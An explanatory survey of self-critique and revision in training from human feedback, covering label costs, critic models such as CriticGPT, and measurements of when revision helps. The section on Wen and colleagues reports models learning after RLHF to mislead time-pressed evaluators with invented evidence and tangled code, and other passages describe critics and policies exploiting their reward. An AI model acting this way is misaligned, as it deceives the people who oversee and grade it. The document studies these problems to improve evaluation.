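# Self-critique and revision in training from human feedback: replacing labels and assisting evaluators

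## What human feedback costs, and where self-critique enters

Self-critique and revision is a technique for improving a language model's output. The model writes an answer, then a critique of what is wrong with it, then a revision meant to fix the fault. Some developers train the model on its own revisions or verdicts, so they need fewer human judgements. Others show the critiques to human evaluators, hoping to help them judge better. Both uses grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for turning people's opinions of answers into a training signal, and both aim to address its weaknesses.

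### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but does not make it follow instructions. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF uses human comparisons instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. People without special expertise compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour.

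*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for language models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model), and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sampled answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The second model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

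The unit of human work in the middle step is the preference label, an evaluator's recorded judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second answer.

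The model that learns from these labels is the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula yields 0.73, which means the model predicts that 73 in 100 evaluators would choose Ramaphosa. A difference of 3 would raise the figure to 0.95. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give 0.73 again, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. Reward scores therefore only rank answers, and one answer still ranks higher when both are false.

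The final step maximises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version. Without this penalty, the model exploits the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an example. A 28-year-old man had asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A model optimised too heavily for reward wrote an abusive, misspelled summary of his post that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

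### What limits the labels

An ordinary human label costs little, but projects need many of them. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $1.30 per label, dividing the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset by the number of samples. In the same paper, a comparison that models both generate and label costs between one and two cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range for human labels, $0.10 to $0.70. Summarisation alone took 60,000 labels in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which would cost $78,000 at $1.30 each.

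Time can limit human labeling before money does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, 60,000 labels take 20 to 30 weeks, and by then the model that produced the answers may be out of date.

Expert labels are expensive. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. At the top rate, five minutes of a lawyer's time costs about $33. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

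Evaluators also disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the gymnastics example, two labelers gave the same verdict on 72% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Taking the most common verdict of three labelers, instead of relying on one, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement also varies by task. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers each judged the same 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% for general helpfulness and 60% for summaries.

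Some of this is carelessness, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording or a real difference in values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded answers express no stable preference. When they removed the least consistent evaluators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. What a reward model learns therefore depends on who did the labeling. Ouyang and colleagues say that their model follows the preferences of their labelers and researchers, and don't claim that it follows "human values" more broadly.

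Random errors shrink as labels accumulate, but errors that labelers share do not, and a model trained on them will learn them. In 2019, OpenAI's labelers were told to ensure accuracy and came to favour summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the GPT‑2 model learned to copy. In the later summarisation project, labelers preferred longer summaries, and the summaries from OpenAI's models grew to the maximum permitted length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same bias towards length among the common faults of preference data, along with standards that shift over time and a preference for fluent wrong answers.

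The most troublesome errors are those an evaluator has no practical chance of seeing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what RLHF does in that situation. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

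After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Among items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, Wen and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The students spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF, so they were not making less effort. But the model now invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried.

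Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the code that made the training unrealistic. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and it did not give the reward model the passage. When they repaired one of the three set-ups, using full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they did not repeat the tests on people. The version of their analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that a person with three minutes cannot check a long passage either, so a reward model without the passage imitates a realistic evaluator.

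The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem statements, but even the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect. The experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It still shows how readily people short of time accept wrong answers that come with good arguments, since they accepted 41% of them even before RLHF.

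### One pass through the loop

An evaluator in that position would be helped if someone pointed out the invented statistic. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out such errors. In one of their examples, the source text is a short story whose narrator describes a quiet, unusual king and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The prompt asks for a summary of the story's setting.

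The model answers that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, with the king as its main character. When asked for a critique, it writes that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. When asked for a revision, it writes that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft, and changes little else. This is self-critique because the same model wrote the answer, the critique and the revision. The critic (the model that writes the critique) therefore has no information that the model lacked when it answered.

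The remaining step is the judgement, and a developer's first option is to skip the human evaluator. The developer records the revision as better than the original, or adds it to the examples the model will imitate, without anyone reading the story. This is called substitution, because an AI judgement replaces a human label. The best-known case is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on revisions and model-made labels.

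The other option is to keep the evaluator and show them the critique. A person who might have passed the first summary now reads that it omits the video game, checks the last line of the story, and marks the summary down. This is amplification, in which a person still makes the judgement and AI help improves it. OpenAI had already done something similar with books. Reading a whole book to judge one summary is slow, and *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that evaluators found the job much easier when they had summaries of the chapters. Experiments have since tested the idea directly by giving evaluators critiques.

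Substitution and amplification differ in what happens when the critique is wrong. Suppose the critique had said that the story takes place in a dream. Under substitution, the revision would include that error and become training data. Under amplification, a person could reject the claim by checking the story, if they took the time to do so. Amplification therefore still requires a paid evaluator, and it doesn't save labels as substitution does. It uses the same number of labels, or more time on each, to make them more accurate.

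Neither option runs without people. Human work can enter the loop at five points:

- Prompts. OpenAI's contractors had to write the first ones themselves, because customers rarely sent the earlier models anything that looked like an instruction, as Ouyang and colleagues explain. Banerjee and colleagues had a model write them.
- Written principles. Someone decides what counts as a flaw, whether in a rule the model reads or in instructions to evaluators.
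- Example critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained on human demonstrations, and released tens of thousands of human-written critiques, revisions and ratings of critiques.
- Labels on answers, or on the critiques themselves.
- Final checks. The 50 comparisons per task in *Human or Synthetic?* served this purpose: the researchers wanted to know whether their AI judge agreed with people.

Replacing human labels with self-critique can leave every other human input in place. A developer who reports training "without human labels" may still have relied on a lot of human writing, so a count of human input has to cover all five.

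### Checking a flaw and finding one

Saunders and colleagues state that amplification depends on the help being easier to judge than the answer. They give the example of software, where confirming a bug that someone has described takes less work than finding it. In one of their artificial test tasks, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. A reader has to redo the sum to find the mistake, but if a critique says the sixth digit from the right should be 4, the reader only has to check that column.

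The premise is plausible for flaws of this kind, but it covers only the flaws a critique states. An evaluator who confirms two of them learns nothing about a third that the critic missed. Some critiques are also no easier to check than the answer itself. Anyone can verify that the king's story mentions Minecraft, but whether a summary of the setting *should* mention it is a matter of judgement, on which the critique already gives one view. The premise also lends little support to substitution, where no person does the checking. Substitution needs the stronger assumption that the model's own verdict is right often enough to train on.

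Before the work on critiques, OpenAI had suggested at the end of its summarisation project that evaluators could use tools built with machine learning, and that human feedback could in turn improve those tools. Saunders and colleagues trace their approach to three earlier proposals. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of a model, and the model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use those assistants to evaluate harder tasks.

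In all three, a person still makes the final judgement, but how much of the work that person does is unsettled. In 2022, OpenAI said its long-run aim was assistants that can take on "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", while people concentrate on communicating what they prefer. The evaluator would then no longer check the flaws, and it becomes hard to tell whether the assistant is amplifying the evaluator's judgement or substituting for it.

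## How a model is trained to write critiques

Both uses of self-critique depend on a model that writes good critiques. Any model that follows instructions will write a critique on request, and Saunders and colleagues found these critiques surprisingly helpful for models with no training on the task. Their trained critic wrote more helpful critiques, and people wrote the most helpful ones. Developers have trained critics using critiques that people wrote, people's rankings of critiques that models wrote, and automatic measures of what a critique achieves.

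### Imitating human critiques

The most direct method is to collect critiques from people and train the model to reproduce them word by word. Saunders and colleagues did this for summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of the Minecraft story. They trained a single model on six tasks:

- Answering: given a question, write an answer.
- Detecting flaws: given a question and an answer, say whether the answer has a flaw.
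- Critiquing: given the same two texts, describe a flaw.
- Judging critiques: given a question, an answer and a critique, say whether the critique is valid and helpful.
- Revising with a critique: write a new answer that deals with the fault.
- Revising without a critique: write a better answer, given only the old one.

Because one model does everything, any mistake it can recognise should be within the critic's reach.

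Most of these tasks need text from a model as their input, so the data had to be collected in rounds. Labelers first read passages, wrote questions about them and answered the questions. After a model had learned from those answers, labelers rated the model's answers from 1 to 7 and critiqued them. Each critique had to make one specific point and have a severity level, from minor to critical. For many critiques, the labeler also wrote a revision that fixed the flaw, each building on the previous revision. Any rating below 7 required at least one critique, so the yes-or-no labels for detecting flaws took no extra work. An answer counted as flawless if it had no critiques. In the last round, the model wrote between 8 and 16 critiques of an answer, and labelers marked the helpful ones.

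Those marks taught the model to rank its own critiques. When it judges a critique, it assigns a probability to the word "Yes" and another to the word "No", and the helpfulness score is

helpfulness = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A developer can sample many critiques of one answer and keep the one with the highest score. The score is also needed to filter critiques, because the critic always names a flaw, even in a perfect answer. But the score only predicts what a labeler would say, so a false critique that would convince a labeler also scores well.

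Artificial tasks don't need human labelers because a program can generate the critiques. For six-digit sums and alphabetical lists, Saunders and colleagues wrote programs that could determine the right answer and generate a correct critique of a wrong one. They produced 50,000 training critiques for each task. Human labelers are needed when no program can check whether an answer is right.

NVIDIA has used imitation on a larger scale. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques of general, scientific, programming and multilingual answers from more than 7,000 people and barred them from using language models. Three to five people critiqued each answer in 50 to 250 words. The team kept the three critiques whose overall verdicts agreed most closely, because early inspection suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. This makes the data cleaner, but it can also discard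 a critique from the only person who noticed a real flaw, and evaluators most need help with flaws that are easy to miss.

Imitation also limits which flaws the critic learns to point out, because the training data contains no critiques of flaws that every labeler overlooks. Saunders and colleagues thought their critic was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. It can still help any one labeler, since it has learned from all of them and each overlooks different things.

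### Ranking critiques of code with known bugs

With RLHF, people only have to recognise a good critique, not write one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic for Python code. Sampling several critiques of each ordinary ChatGPT answer and asking contractors which is best would be difficult, because contractors would have to find a serious bug themselves to know whether a critique missed it. They might also be unable to check an obscure claim, and many answers contain no serious bug. The critic's training would therefore depend on people who cannot fully evaluate an answer, the same people it is supposed to help.

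OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. In one example, a function created n separate empty lists. A contractor changed it to create one empty list and repeat it n times. The output looks the same, but adding an item to any of the lists now adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, and if it found the bug every time, they were supposed to insert a subtler one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the inserted bugs became noticeably harder to find.

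The same contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was their own description of the bug. They rated, on scales from 1 to 7, whether each critique named the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained to predict the overall ranking.

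Because the bug was inserted deliberately, the contractor can check whether a critique mentions the repeated list by comparing the critique with a description of the bug, without reviewing the program again. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed on this question far more often than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Contractors also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a known bug. Agreement matters because a reward model can learn only what is consistent in the rankings. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and the team suspects this was because the rankings were noisier. However, GPT-4 did the scoring in that comparison, and the team did not repeat it with people.

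The answer key covers only the inserted bug, so the contractor has to check any other claims in the critique without help. The training signal is therefore more reliable about whether the critic found the inserted bug than about whether it made up other bugs.

Inserted bugs were also more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than the natural bugs contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of bugs that contractors rarely inserted. Even so, the training carried over to natural bugs. On code containing ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of comparisons with one from ChatGPT and in 63% of comparisons with one from another contractor. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a larger model without this training would need about 30 times the computing power to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

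### Flaws caught and flaws hallucinated

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also reports more hallucinated flaws, meaning faults that the answer does not have. One of CriticGPT's critiques has a milder form of this problem. ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only inside a directory named "/safedir", and the function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. It also listed as a flaw that the function opened files only for reading, though the user had not asked for anything else.

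Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that runs each time the critic writes. Every comment in a critique begins by quoting a piece of the code, so the search can force the critic to comment by starting a quotation for it. The critic writes four possible openings, and the reward model keeps the best two. The critic then extends each of these in four ways, and the reward model again keeps two. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest total:

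total = reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0, and one with four comments has a score of 0.7. With a modifier of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. With a modifier of 0.2, the longer one does, 1.5 to 1.4. In the experiments, different modifiers produced an average of two to five comments per critique, and the standard version of CriticGPT makes four. Changing the modifier makes the critiques longer or more selective without any new training.

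Nobody knows which setting is best. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect a full set of RLHF labels at each setting and train a model on each set, which McAleese and colleagues say is prohibitively expensive. The best setting probably depends on how the developer uses the critiques. When critiques replace human labels, there is no evaluator to reject a false claim, so the developer has reason to choose a stricter setting. The team describes the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "still quite high" even with the search, and human critiques contained far fewer.

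### Rewarding a critique for its effect

Contractors are the expensive part of CriticGPT's training, and later work tries to do without them. McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert the bugs. *SPC* (2025) does this for mathematics, with one model that turns a correct step of a solution into a wrong one and another that tries to catch it. A model, rather than a person, checks that the new step is wrong by completing the solution many times from each version of the step. The pair enters the training data only if at least 75% of attempts from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a single model corrupts its own reasoning and learns to recover. Both methods use problems with known final answers instead of contractors' records of the bugs they inserted.

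Known answers also allow a simpler method, which rewards a critique if the model's answer is correct after it reads the critique and revises. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested this on school mathematics by training only the critic and keeping the answering model fixed. They found that it trains poor critics. When the reward was 1 for a correct revision and 0 otherwise, the critic became too conservative, preserving right answers but not getting much better at fixing wrong ones. They then gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. That critic fixed more errors but pushed the answering model to change answers that had been correct.

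The cause was the same in both cases. The critic became better at judging one sort of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other, because nothing in the reward depended on its own verdict. *Critique-RL* therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the critic says whether the original answer is correct and earns

r_verdict = 1 if that verdict is true, and 0 if it is false

In the second, it also earns credit for the revision:

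r = r_revision + β × r_verdict

Here r_revision is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and β sets how much weight the verdict still has. A penalty keeps the critic close to the version from the first stage.

With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 45.7% without a critic, 51.8% with a critic trained by imitation, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, up from 67.6% after imitation alone. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. The two-stage design also accounts for only part of the gain. In a smaller model, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%, and on a second benchmark from 56.7% to 53.9%. The critic helped a strong model less, raising accuracy from 79.1% to 80.3% when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the answers.

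Xi and colleagues needed no human critiques. A small model wrote the 6,000 examples used to start training the critic, and the team kept those that led to correct revisions. But every training problem needed a known answer. News summaries have none, so for those the team used scores from a reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Average scores rose from 19.7 to 20.8. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so we can't tell from this result whether readers would prefer the new summaries.

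A critic rewarded for its effect on another model's work can also learn to supply solutions instead of critiques. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains critics to advise a model while it works through a task, and rewards them when the task succeeds. The critic raised a small model's success rate by 25 percentage points on a set of questions called MuSiQue. But on problems that a model can solve in one pass, the critic can learn to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. Doing so earns full reward, but it would be little use to an evaluator, who needs a specific flaw to check and would get a second answer to judge instead.

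For tasks with no correct answer, a judge has to assign the reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses an AI judge that compares the revision with the original and gives a reward of 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. In another version, the judge also reads the critique and scores whether it named a real weakness that the revision then fixed. This makes it harder for a critic to be rewarded for improvements it did not cause. In both versions, training pushes the critic toward whatever the judge tends to approve.

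### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports this problem in a model that checks mathematical proofs. The model earned its reward by predicting the scores experts had given the proofs, so it could give a flawed proof the correct low score, cite errors that the proof did not contain, and still receive the full reward. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies more on experts, who mark the errors in each proof. An AI judge rewards the checking model for finding the marked errors, including the first fatal one. The judge's instructions forbid it to grade the proof for itself.

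The problem is worse when the verdict is a choice between two answers, since a guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that criticise both answers before choosing one. In one example, the two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model chose the right answer, but said both were factually correct and the one it chose was better structured. A human critic found historical errors in the other answer. Judged against human critiques, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

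These figures may be too high. The human critiques come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators justified each choice in only 10 to 50 words. A model that gives a good reason the annotators left out can therefore count as wrong.

To train on the human critiques, Wang and colleagues had another model extract the main points from both texts and measure their overlap. The measure, called F1, falls both when the model omits human points and when it adds points of its own. The reward is then

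- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer,
- 1 if it chooses the right answer and the overlap is 0.5 or less,
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and the overlap is greater than 0.5,

where λ is a bonus of at most 1. The team checked the measure on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. With GPT-5 mini doing the comparison, it agreed with their labels 86% of the time. When they asked the same model directly whether a critique was correct, without a human critique to compare, it agreed 49% of the time. Like a contractor with an inserted bug, the model judged much better with an answer key.

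Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. The team trained another model on those pairs to predict the bonus for the rest, and kept updating it as the critiques changed during training. Wang and colleagues report that the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. However, their seven individual scores average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two percentage points than three.

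The critics also learned to exploit the reward. An early version counted only how many human points the critique covered, so the model learned to pile up criticisms. CriticGPT's length modifier controls the same trade-off between coverage and excess criticism. Under the F1 measure, long training led the model to keep repeating one criticism, until the team told the comparing model to check for repetition. *EnGRICH* (2026) refines the comparison by splitting a critique into single claims before matching them. The model that does the splitting sees neither the human critiques nor the correct choice, so it cannot tailor the claims to either.

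### The labour a critic consumes

The table shows how many items people contributed to each critic's training data. The figures for CriticGPT are estimates, calculated by dividing the total length of the texts by their average length. The figure for *HelpSteer3* is based on an assumption of three critiques per answer.

| Critic | What people wrote | What people judged | Other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
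| Saunders and colleagues | 49,500 answers, 34,500 critiques, 33,500 revisions | 41,700 model critiques | None |
| *HelpSteer3* | About 245,000 critiques; revisions of 14,500 answers | Overall helpfulness, within each critique | None |
| CriticGPT | About 7,300 bugs with descriptions | About 45,000 model critiques | ChatGPT's preference labels |
| *Critique-RL* | No critiques | No critiques | Known answers, or a reward model |
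| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Short reasons for 36,255 choices | The same choices | Preference labels from other datasets; a model to compare critiques |

Saunders and colleagues used more human writing and judgement than OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project, which used 60,000 labels, and they list the amount of human data among the reasons their work is hard to replicate. CriticGPT needed far fewer written texts, but writing each one took skill. Its contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, and collecting the data took several months. *Critique-RL* used problems that came with answers, so it seems to need no human data. For problems without answers, it used an existing reward model, and the preference labels used to train that model should also count as human data.

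CriticGPT's figures allow a rough estimate of when a critic begins to save work. Its training data covered about 13,000 programs, including some 5,700 without inserted bugs. Contractors took a median of 50 minutes to critique one program. If preparing a program and rating its critiques also took 50 minutes, the data took nearly 11,000 hours to produce, and the critic would have to replace about 13,000 human critiques to save that much time. This estimate applies only where someone would otherwise have paid for the critiques. In ordinary RLHF nobody writes them, so training a critic to advise evaluators is worth the work only if it improves the labels enough.

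## Whether criticising an answer leads to a better one

An evaluator can use a critique that names a real flaw even if nobody fixes the answer. Training on revisions also requires the model to turn the critique into a better answer and to leave good answers alone. Models often spoil correct answers when revising, so a model can fix many of its errors and still end up less accurate than before.

### The arithmetic of a revision

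Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of right answers that the revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the revision is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

When a model revises its answers, it might make 5% of the right ones wrong (b = 0.05) and 15% of the wrong ones right (c = 0.15). If half the answers are right at first, revision raises accuracy to 0.475 + 0.075 = 0.55. If 80% are right at first, revision lowers accuracy to 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79. The rates are the same in both cases, but at 80% accuracy the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so revision loses more right answers than it gains.

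Accuracy rises only while a is below c / (b + c), which is 0.75 for these values. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* and show that repeated revision moves accuracy towards it from either side. A model that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.55, 0.59 and 0.62 in the first three rounds and never exceeds 0.75, while one that starts at 0.8 falls towards 0.75. This assumes that b and c stay constant, which is only roughly true, since the errors left after several rounds are probably the harder ones to fix.

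The formula can also be used to calculate how many training labels are backwards when a developer labels every revision as better than the original. At a = 0.5, revision corrects 7.5% of all answers and spoils 2.5%, so a quarter of the labels are backwards among pairs with exactly one right answer. At a = 0.8, it corrects 3% and spoils 4%, so 57% of those labels are backwards. Labels from the same model can therefore be useful on hard questions but misleading on easy ones.

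### Critiques compared with trying again

A model may improve an answer just by rewriting it, so a better revision doesn't prove that the critique helped. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared summaries revised using a critique with direct revisions, written without one. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Constitutional AI. In Saunders and colleagues' main experiment, the model could also keep its original summary if its own flaw detector rated the original higher. That option protects good answers, so it lowers b.

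Large models improved their summaries both by revising them directly and by revising them from a critique, while small models gained little or nothing. Without the option of keeping the original summary, small models did exceptionally badly at revising from a critique. For large models, critique-based revisions beat direct ones only if the model first wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. The results were noisy, but choosing from more critiques seemed to help.

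With roughly the computing power needed to write and rank many critiques, the model could instead write eight new summaries from scratch and keep the best, which worked about as well. The team found this mildly surprising, since a new summary does not inherit the faults of a poor draft. Choosing the best of eight direct revisions appeared to work better than either. So for a developer who only wants better summaries, the written critique added little beyond what ranking several attempts could provide.

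The best-known version of the loop appeared a year later in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which used a single model and no extra training. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven tasks, from dialogue to mathematics. People preferred the results to answers written in one pass, and the results also scored higher on automatic measures. Performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

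Huang and colleagues soon challenged this optimism in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang's team found models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Stav and colleagues add that some of the gains in earlier work depended on access to the correct answers. If researchers use an answer key to decide which answers the model should revise, the model cannot make a right answer wrong, so b is zero. In the example above, accuracy would then rise from 0.80 to 0.83 instead of falling to 0.79. Nobody has an answer key for new questions, so the fairer test is intrinsic self-correction, meaning revision without outside information such as test results, search or human comments.

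### When intrinsic self-correction helps

Studies from 2026 measured how often revision fixes wrong answers and spoils correct ones on different tasks. Stav and colleagues tested five models on logic problems, reasoning puzzles, expert-level exam questions and word games. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on school mathematics, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and problems in causal inference.

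The table applies the formula to six of their results. SAT problems involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH contains hard reasoning puzzles, and HLE contains expert-level exam questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BoolQ the yes-or-no questions. The Llama rows use Zhang's counts, and the others use Stav and colleagues' counts. Revision raises accuracy when the first score is below the break-even figure, c / (b + c).

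| Model and task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Break-even accuracy | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE (multiple choice) | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 14% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (open answers) | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | 95% | 82.3% |
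| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19% | 35% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5% | 35% | 87% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, gained over 25 points and the larger one lost a point, although the larger one changed far fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. A first score of 17.4% is low for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, so some of its gain may reflect an unusually poor first attempt. On the exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with, so the rise doesn't show how unstable its answers were.

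Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 for the yes-or-no questions but only 10 of 28 for mathematics. When Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same yes-or-no answers, average accuracy fell with all five, and fell least with a neutral instruction. Instructions that pushed the model to switch answers spoiled more additional answers than they repaired.

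Revision worked best where the model could check its answer. Finding values that satisfy a long logical formula is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the formula clause by clause. All five of Stav's models improved on these problems, and none changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. The team also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each type of BBEH puzzle for how checkable its answers were. Gains tended to be larger on the more checkable puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.65. On puzzles that scored low on both checkability and the amount of reasoning required, such as recommending a film, revision barely helped or made results worse.

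Asking a model to reconsider its answer can lower its score when the answer has no clear standard, as in the word game Codenames. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved on the same game, so the drop was due to this model's habit of replacing clues and not to the game alone.

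Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with first answers, so they could not separate the effect of revising from that of trying again. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, separated the two by having five models either revise an answer or answer again without seeing it, ten times each. When the task was to pick the explanation that best fits a given answer to a mathematics question, revising was no better than starting again for four models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models guessed the score that went with a film review, revising increased the average squared error of all five by 8% to 29%.

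Tao and colleagues state that revision never significantly beat a new attempt, but in their results Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on questions about the order of events when it revised (54.8%) than when it started again (53.0%). The overall pattern also appeared in newer models. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the explanation task fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after revision.

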